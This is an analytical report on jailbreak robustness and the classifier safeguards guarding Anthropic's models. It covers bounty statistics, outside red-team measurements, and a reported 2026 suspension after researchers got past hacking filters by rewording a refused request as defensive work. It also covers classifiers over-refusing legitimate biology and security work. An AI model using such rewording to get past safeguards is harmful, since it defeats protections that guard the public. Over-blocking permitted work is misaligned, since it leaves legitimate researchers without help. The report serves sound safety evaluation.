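In Anthropic's apps, a blocked Fable 5 request normally gets an answer from an Opus model, so the user gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that developers who call the model directly have to set up this fallback themselves, which is probably why Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of a fallback in their 1,945 refused items. To discourage organised attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those stopped by the biology filter. A legitimate user who triggers that filter can therefore pay for a refused request.

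False-positive rates don't count deliberate refusals of legitimate work. After the August update, Fable 5 still hands off much work in virology, toxicology and molecular design because the same work could help someone make a weapon, and Anthropic advises against using it for professional biology research or drug development. A block counts as a false positive only if the request falls outside what the constitution tells the classifier to stop, so a vaccine researcher can be refused without raising the rate. A developer could therefore widen the list of blocked subjects and report a lower error rate while refusing more legitimate work.

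There is less evidence about the effect on security researchers, and most of it comes from Anthropic. The company uses similar classifiers to block help with offensive hacking, and it tells users to expect high fallback rates even though Fable 5 can help with routine security tasks. In September 2026, it named biology, the copying of its models and advanced AI development as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which implies that its security filter has a higher one. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, notes that releases before Fable 5 had also annoyed security researchers.

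Anthropic's remedy for both groups is to verify users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to other Claude models with more permissive biology filters, and its Cyber Verification Program lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for looser security filters on Opus. Such checks spare approved users some refusals without loosening the filters for everyone, but they probably suit staff at established institutions better than students or independent researchers, who have less proof to offer.

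## How strong is the evidence that robustness has improved?

The production system needs far less compute to run than the classifiers it replaced, and it refuses fewer requests. Anthropic also reports that it is harder to break. The main evidence, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that testers found per thousand queries. This rate fell 73%, from 0.0187 for the last-generation system (13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries) to 0.0051 for the production system (one in 198,000).

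### How much a single find can show

The production system's rate is based on a single vulnerability, so it could change a lot by chance. If testers had found one more, the rate would have been 0.0101, which is worse than the rates for the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade (both about 0.0088).

A 95% interval shows how far chance could move these figures. It gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well, assuming that testers find vulnerabilities at random, at a steady average rate per query. For the production system, an average of 5.6 finds per 198,000 queries would produce one find or none only 2.5% of the time, so 5.6 is the top of the range. An average of 0.025 finds would produce at least one only 2.5% of the time, so 0.025 is the bottom. Dividing both by 198 gives the interval per thousand queries.

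| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the systems is real, though, so it is better to compare the systems directly. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest systems together, and 22.2% of the queries went to the newest. If both systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22.2% chance of turning up in the newest, so about three of the 14 should have done so. The chance of one or none is

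0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.030 + 0.119 ≈ 0.15

A result this favourable to the new system would therefore occur about one time in seven even if nothing had improved. Researchers usually want that figure to be below one in twenty. The main problem is that Anthropic stopped testing too early to tell whether robustness had improved. Twice as much testing with the same rate of finds, two in 396,000 queries, would have brought the figure down to about one in twenty.

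The evidence is somewhat better for the redesign as a whole. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. By the same calculation, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. But the test is one-sided, and grouping the three newer systems makes sense mainly after seeing the results.

There is almost no statistical evidence that the production system is harder to break than the exchange classifier or the cascade. Testers found a total of seven vulnerabilities in those two systems over 795,000 queries. At that rate, they would have found between one and two in the production system, and they found one. The results modestly support the idea that judging the answer together with the question helped. They don't show whether adding the probe helped further, although the probe uses so little compute that it would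 be justified even if it didn't improve robustness.

### What counts as a query, and what counts as an hour

The calculation above treats every query as an equal chance to find a flaw. Many testers of the production system probably used scripts, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report total hours for the other three systems. If testers automated more in the later rounds, they would have sent more queries for the same amount of thought, and the number of flaws found per query would have fallen even if the system was no harder to break.

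Vulnerabilities also aren't found independently. Someone who finds one method can often use it for a second report, and several testers may know the same trick. The 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system could come from a few ideas, which would make the true uncertainty wider than the intervals in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. That system had only one find, so its minimum is the time that find took. The minimum of 13 finds will nearly always be much shorter. If discovery times varied randomly around an average of 30 hours, for example, the quickest of 13 would take only two or three hours on average. The measure therefore favours whichever system had the fewest finds. The team acknowledges that its other measures depend much more than the rate does on how much testing each system received.

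### What else changed between the tests

Anthropic changed the bounty, the questions and the guarded model between tests, and these changes could have moved the rate in either direction.

For the last two systems, Anthropic introduced a higher top reward, free access and sample questions, which may have made testers more effective. If so, the newer systems are more robust than their rates suggest.

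Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which probably reduced the number of high-risk vulnerabilities reported. Testers had less reason to report attacks that answered six or seven of the eight questions, even though these still count as high-risk. It also replaced four of the questions, and the new ones may have been harder or easier.

The guarded model changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 and then to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more capable model might refuse more reliably, but it might also understand a request disguised in a complicated way that an older model would have gotten wrong.

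The published figures are not enough to work out the net effect. A better test would have randomly assigned the same group of testers to the old and new systems, with the same questions and pay. Anthropic could reasonably decline to pay people to attack a system it had already decided to replace, but without such a test the size of the improvement is unknown.

### How long government experts need

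The best-known outside measurement is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute recorded how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The older system took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked on it. The newer one needed a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

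This evidence is useful because the developers neither chose the testers nor graded the results. But it consists of only two measurements, and the institute doesn't name the systems or say whether the same company made them. The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the increase as an improvement between model generations. The report supports only the narrower claim that one leading system was much harder to break than another released half a year earlier.

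The difference matters because robustness varies widely between companies at any one time. Davies, who leads this work at the institute, said in his talk that the latest models from different companies took his team from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. If the two systems in the report came from different companies, part of the 40-fold gap could be due to differences between companies rather than change over time.

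Davies also compared subjects within a single model. Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse, which was heavily defended, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer's improvement can therefore be real but limited to the subjects its filters were trained on. Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

The institute attributes the progress to extra layers of defence, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers find. It found little support for a simpler explanation, that smarter models are harder to fool. When it compared models' robustness in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). This gives some support to Cunningham and colleagues' view that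 changing the guarded model between their tests didn't matter much, although the competition tested different attacks on different systems.

### More recent measurements, in a different subject

The institute's later results each cover a single model, and most of the published ones are about hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against hacking on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

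The next model did no better on this measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report for a family of models released in July, describes several rounds of testing by the institute and fixes by OpenAI. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

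Unlike ordinary attackers, these testers could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need much longer. Hacking is also harder to filter than biology, because so much legitimate security work looks the same as an attack. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky biology examples in the company's own test set and 80.6% of the hacking examples. The result shows that well-informed experts could still jailbreak one of the most heavily defended models of mid-2026 in hours. But because of these differences, the time they took can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology in the Trends Report, and it doesn't show that safeguards stopped improving.

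### Why another test of the same model found nothing

In the same month, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that family. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the researchers automatically combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts against each of four models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

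| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, so the absence of any on the other two models is unlikely to be luck. This is probably the strongest evidence that good safeguards make a difference, because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models and the comparison is between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

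However, the comparison is between companies and covers only known techniques. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor. Developers can train their filters on the same public list of attacks, while the institute's experts invented new attacks for the system they were testing. The two results are compatible because the model blocked attacks that were already public but failed against people who spent a few hours developing new ones.

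If FAR.AI spent $14,200 without finding anything, the true average cost of a find could still be lower, because the search may have been unlucky. With an average of about $4,700, a $14,200 search would have a 5% chance of finding nothing.

Neither kind of test measures how often a model answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio sent GPT-5.6 Sol a set of high-risk biology questions after the model's limited release, and the model refused 66% of them (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). The best models on that test refuse over 90%. SecureBio and OpenAI may define "high-risk" differently, so some of the other 34% may be answers that OpenAI intends to allow. A time-to-jailbreak figure would miss the answers that OpenAI doesn't intend to allow, because getting them took no attack.

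### What a jailbreak does to the model's ability

A jailbreak that gets past every filter can still leave the user with a worse model. The two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4 cut its GPQA score from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Because guessing among four choices gives 25%, the raw scores understate the damage. Suppose that the model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest:

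score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

By this estimate, Opus 4 could answer about 66% of the questions in normal use, 32% under the milder attack and 10% under the more damaging one. Someone relying on the model under the more damaging attack would usually get a wrong answer.

OpenAI's results suggest that not every jailbreak weakens the model, so developers still have reason to worry about them. The company spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that take up to hundreds of steps. With OpenAI's blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The institute's jailbreaks did get past the live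 safeguards, and they also seemed to preserve the model's ability on public hacking tests.

The two companies tested different abilities, so the results don't contradict each other. Both attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured split up the request and disguised the answer, which gives the model extra work on top of the science. An attack that needs less disguise should reduce the model's performance less.

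### How fragile the uplift estimate is

The largest number in this literature comes from the uplift model of Sharma and colleagues. If a novice has a 0.95 chance of completing each of 50 steps without the classifiers and a 0.77 chance with them, the classifiers make the novice about 36,000 times less likely to finish all 50.

That reduction depends on there being no second attempts. Suppose instead that the person can try each step once more, and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. The chance of failing both attempts is 0.05² without the classifiers and 0.23² with them. The chance of completing a step is then

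- unguarded: 1 − 0.0025 = 0.9975
- guarded: 1 − 0.0529 = 0.9471

Over 50 steps, these become 88% and 6.6%, and the reduction shrinks from 36,000 times to about 13.

The assumption about second attempts favors the attacker. The 0.77 is an average over full answers and answers with half the detail. If a half-detailed answer stays half-detailed no matter how often the person asks, a second attempt helps less, because the person is following the same poor instructions again. In that case the reduction is about 190-fold. The table compares several versions of the model.

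| Assumption | Completes all 50 steps, unguarded | Completes all 50 steps, guarded | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000 times |
| Half-detailed answers are enough 80% of the time, not 50% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 26 times |
| One retry per step, with the same answer | 88% | 0.5% | 190 times |
| One retry per step, with a fresh answer | 88% | 6.6% | 13 times |
| Two retries per step, with fresh answers | 99% | 54% | 1.8 times |
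| Attacker has a universal jailbreak | 7.7% | 7.7% | none |

Small changes to unmeasured assumptions change the result by factors of hundreds or thousands. The calculation raises the chance of completing one step to the 50th power, so any error in that chance compounds.

The ratio can also understate the classifiers' benefit. With one retry and a fresh answer, the classifiers reduce the chance of success by a factor of only 13, but that is a drop from 88% to 6.6%. In the published version, they reduce it from 7.7% to almost nothing, a much smaller absolute change. If retries are easy in practice, the classifiers prevent more successes, even though more attackers still get through.

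Real retries are probably harder than this allows, because a novice may not find out that a step has failed until several steps later.

The last row of the table matters most. If 1% of attackers obtain a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's ability intact, and everyone else faces the published odds, the average chance of success is about 1% of 7.7%, because the other 99% contribute almost nothing. The classifiers then reduce the overall risk by a factor of about 100, and it hardly matters whether the figure for the other attackers is 36,000 or 100,000. If 10% of attackers have a jailbreak, the risk falls by a factor of about 10.

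Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, which restores some of the protection. If a jailbroken model gave a 0.90 chance of success per step instead of 0.95, the chance of completing 50 steps would fall from 7.7% to 0.5%. But under this model of risk, once a jailbreak exists, the risk depends more on how many people can get it than on how the filters affect everyone else.

### What "robust for 1,700 hours" means

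Anthropic says the production system withstood more than 1,700 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. The total across all participants is roughly one person's working year, or about nine weeks of full-time work for five people.

The 1,736-hour total includes the time of everyone who tried and failed, so it isn't the time an attacker would need. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in the test reported spending 30 hours on it. An organisation deciding whether to attack the system would care about both numbers, since it can't know in advance which of its people will succeed.

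Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but this only loosely limits how often people can find one. If testers found them at random at an average of one every 580 hours, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in that time. At the rate in the February 2025 challenge, taken as one in about 3,700 hours, the chance would be about 63%. The result would therefore be more likely than not even if the production system were no more robust than the 2025 demo. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different standards for an answer, but 1,736 hours is too few to tell the two systems apart.

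Hours of testing also aren't directly comparable across testers and methods. The institute's testers can read a monitor's reasoning, which bounty participants usually can't. An automated system can make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to think of one. UK AISI spent months developing its automated attack, but someone who reuses a finished method skips that work, so the hours spent finding a jailbreak are a poor measure of how long it takes to use one.

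The institute's own 40-fold result depends on which attacks were public. Its experts broke the older system in 10 minutes because somebody else had already published the attack. If the attack that took seven hours became public and the developer didn't repair the flaw, the newer system would also take minutes to break. A long time to the first jailbreak is useful mainly because it gives the developer time to find and repair the flaw before others learn of it.

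The published hours therefore support only the claim that people with a certain level of skill, access and reward, working on a fixed set of questions, did not meet a particular standard in the time they had. They are not evidence that the next attacker will need as long. Results are even harder to compare across companies, because FAR.AI requires an attack to work on more than three-quarters of requests, Anthropic's bounty required success on all eight, and each tester grades answers differently. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has released the first version of a common method for rating jailbreak severity. The method covers safeguards against hacking, so the filters for biological and chemical weapons still have no shared scale.

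## What happened when classifiers guarded models on public release?

Bug bounties use fixed questions, and participants report what they find. After release, anyone can attack a model, and nobody has to report anything. Anthropic has sold models guarded by its classifiers since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In June 2026, the US government in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw a newer model, Claude Fable 5, three days after release because of a reported way around the model's safeguards against hacking.

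### What Anthropic promised with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had released earlier Claude models under AI Safety Level 2, which it said at the time included training them to refuse dangerous questions about weapons. For Opus 4, it added the classifiers and a plan for repairing them. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted its requirement to be robust to persistent misuse as meaning that it should identify the most likely ways an AI model could help someone get a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings under which the safeguards would have to cover every route or never fail.

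The closest Anthropic came to a measurable promise was its expectation that highly effective universal jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". Whether that holds depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how fast Anthropic repairs them, which it expected to take 1 to 10 days in many cases. If a repair takes five days, a new public jailbreak can appear at most once every 25 to 50 days for the expectation to hold.

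If a jailbreak works on one day in every five to ten, a person would have one for 6 to 12 days of a 60-day project and could send dozens of questions on each. Anthropic argues that a novice needs advice that responds to whatever goes wrong along the way. It acknowledges some uncertainty about this, since a person might get a full plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model.

To support its claim about repairing classifiers, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming by date. A language model wrote variations on the first half, and the team trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The share of graduate-level biology questions wrongly blocked also rose, from 17.9% to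 21.5%. Both halves came from the same red teaming, and many testers presumably kept to the same methods, so a wholly new attack would be a harder test.

Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and offered bounties of $1,500 to $26,000. It estimated that a skilled tester might need 50 hours, so the top bounty would pay $520 an hour. The four people who answered every question in the February 2025 challenge also averaged 50 hours.

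Later bounties counted jailbreaks per query or per hour of work. Neither figure converts into days of public availability, so outsiders can't use them to check the promise. Under a separate rule in the safeguards report, if the output filters were down and the model answered harmful questions, Anthropic would treat that as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation. The contractor chats that ran without the biology filters could fall under that rule, depending on what the contractors asked.

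### One model, two levels of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend or maintain critical software, because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. On 9 June it put a successor, Claude Fable 5, on general sale behind a new set of classifiers. Glasswing partners got the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards against hacking lifted.

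Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic said in its launch post that flagged requests would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It said it had set the classifiers more strictly than it would like. It also planned a third version of the model for some biomedical researchers, which would drop the biology and chemistry classifiers but keep the hacking ones.

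Tiered access of this kind helps when a defender and an attacker may send identical requests, a problem that a better classifier can't fully solve. A company that knows who is asking can sometimes tell them apart. But the vetted tier then depends on checks on people, and the 2025 safeguards report had listed ways to get around such checks, including passing the vetting as a bad actor and stealing an approved customer's access key.

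Anthropic's evidence for Fable 5's robustness at launch was encouraging but limited. Participants in an outside bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the 2025 filters had received more testing. An unnamed partner tried harmful hacking requests with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

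The company wrote that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. It began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so it could look for attacks spread over many requests. The institute had urged developers in February to look for such attacks.

### Three days from release to suspension

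Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its filters normally blocked. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic before Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the administration.

Senior officials then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Digital Today reports that Amodei called the finding a specific method, not a broad jailbreak or a serious threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making the wrong decision.

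The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official described hours of talks early on Friday 12 June, in which the administration failed to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks were about a request and the later call was about a demand.

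The letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when he realised the order would take the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

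### Was it a jailbreak?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower ones, and that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any provider. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, it argued, no company could release a new model. Anthropic also argued that the finding gave attackers nothing new, because other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

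The second argument is better. The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks was based on weapons development, where a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. In hacking, however, a competent attacker may need only one flaw in one program, so a narrow jailbreak might be enough.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more support for the claim that nothing new had leaked. It reported that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also reported that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

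Because Haiku also passes this test, the comparison doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done with harder material. To rule out a serious leak, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that only the strongest models can find. In its post, Anthropic reports no such test and states only that the technique, as reported, exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

The most detailed independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the site of her company, Luta Security, she wrote that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request, then complied when they reworded it as routine defensive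 work. The researchers needed several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. She doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help every day. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she says that Anthropic isn't paying her.

Much of this dispute is about which requests the filters should block. Fable 5's filters refused the first request, but rewording it got similar work out of the model, so the safeguards failed to do what Anthropic had set them to do. Moussouris objects to Anthropic's choice of what to block. Anthropic takes a similar view, describing the behaviour as a borderline case that the filters blocked only out of caution.

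On Sunday 14 June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and writing working attacks, but argued that other models are too. They wrote that withdrawing the best tools hurt defenders while adversaries kept advancing. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported about 100 signatories the next day, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later reported more than 120, and said the letter also asked for a new process for assessing AI risk.

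The letter is good evidence about what defenders already do with AI but weak evidence about the Amazon finding, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. The signatories' claim that these models aren't unique is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as finding and exploiting flaws "more effectively than any other model".

### The government's reasons

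That description partly explains why officials took the report seriously. Anthropic had said publicly that, without safeguards, Fable 5's abilities could be misused to cause serious damage. The classifiers were the main difference between a model on general sale and one that the company gave only to selected partners. A large company with a stake in Anthropic then reported that a change of wording had got past the classifiers. Officials could reasonably worry about what a determined attacker would manage, even if the first example was harmless.

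Officials also didn't rely on Amazon alone. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, reviewed the findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

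Other reported reasons for the export controls had little to do with the classifiers. One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a worry that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. If so, improving Fable 5's filters would not have helped, because Mythos was the version without them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, blamed Amodei for refusing to fix the flaw. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quoted a senior official who also blamed the company's reaction to the concerns.

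These reasons are hard to weigh because the government gave so few details. Anthropic says the letter didn't specify the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company was also already in a dispute with the administration, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks denied any connection and called the issue easy to resolve.

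The procedure drew criticism even from people who want governments to have this power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that dangerous models probably need official oversight, but that this decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Kessler confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require such a review. S&P Global (2026) reports that Democrats on the committee objected to making policy through private letters, and that a Republican also questioned the bureau's approach. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Lutnick that called the order a significant new use of export-control law.

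### The return on 1 July

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem, but that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA found the changes insufficient and asked for more. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true only if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed.

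Mythos 5 came back first, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before lifting the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks offline, so vetted users regained a model with fewer safeguards before the public regained the heavily filtered one. This order suggests that officials had more trust in knowing who the users were than in the filters, though a small group is also easier to approve.

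Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But they would also trigger the classifier about 99 times, on traffic that Anthropic keeps for 30 days.

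The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends them to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She was wrong that Anthropic couldn't block the technique and apparently right that doing so would weaken the model, although Anthropic gave no figure for the added refusals.

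Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin is meant to ensure that an attack which gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. Anthropic had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By its account, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to then had stayed within or near the margin. A wide margin also leads to more reports of "jailbreaks" that got the model to do something harmless, and officials have to decide which reports matter.

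### A scale for how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to rate such reports, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria. The last column below applies them to the Amazon finding, using the published accounts.

| Criterion | What would score high | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
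| Capability gain | The jailbreak speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools offer | Low in Anthropic's tests; officials disagreed |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try with little skill | Mixed: simple rewording, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | High once the press had described it |

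The finding shows why a single score wouldn't be enough. It was simple and soon widely known, but it mattered little if other models gave the same help. In June, Anthropic hadn't said how to combine the four scores, so two parties could agree on all four and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

People would probably disagree most about the first row, because the answer depends on what counts as an existing tool. The proposal compares a jailbreak with whatever is widely available now, including weaker AI models. The 2025 safeguards report, which dealt with weapons, instead measured harm against the tools an attacker would have had in 2023. Against that older baseline, help from an AI model that finds and repairs security flaws would look like a considerable gain. Under the proposal's moving baseline, the same jailbreak is rated less severe each time a competitor releases a stronger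 model, even if the total risk has gone up.

For the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and opened a HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking.

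Techzine agreed that the Amazon finding was minor at most, but saw the scale as an attempt by Anthropic to write the rules for its competitors. It noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of partners, and that Chinese developers of open models have no reason to adopt an American framework. The second objection is harder to answer. OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which has published a first version of its own severity method, but no agreement among American companies covers a model that anyone can download and run without filters.

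### The next release

The suspension affected other companies before anyone had agreed on a scale. Axios reported that at the start of July, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 and talking to officials every day about its release. A 2 June executive order had asked for a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company take part. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't take part.

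Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could attack both before release. It also agreed to report significant jailbreaks and provide the repaired safeguards for testing. It has since released further versions, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes one that individual subscribers and companies can buy.

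## Does this record support the case for making AI safe by trial and correction?

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 and went on to release its successors, just as it had rebuilt the classifiers after testers broke earlier versions. Whether the same cycle can keep much more capable systems safe depends on five premises:

- Developers can see the failures.
- People can survive the failures long enough to correct them.
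- A fix works on more than the failure that prompted it.
- Defence improves at least as fast as attack.
- The next system is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over.

All five conditions have to hold, because repairing faults quickly helps little if the worst ones stay hidden or do their damage before the repair. The classifier record gives fairly good evidence that fixes carry over to similar attacks, but almost none about whether failures are survivable, because the people known to have broken the filters weren't trying to hurt anyone.

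### The case in its proponents' words

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of the case. The company argued that scientific progress usually depends on constantly checking ideas against "ground truth", and that nobody can plan methods for finding and fixing safety problems far in advance. It wanted to study the largest models because some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. It also acknowledged that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

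Anthropic described three scenarios in the same essay. In the optimistic one, existing training techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused work prevents it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so developers must not build one. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, a good record with today's systems would be about equally likely in either case, and would be little help in telling them apart.

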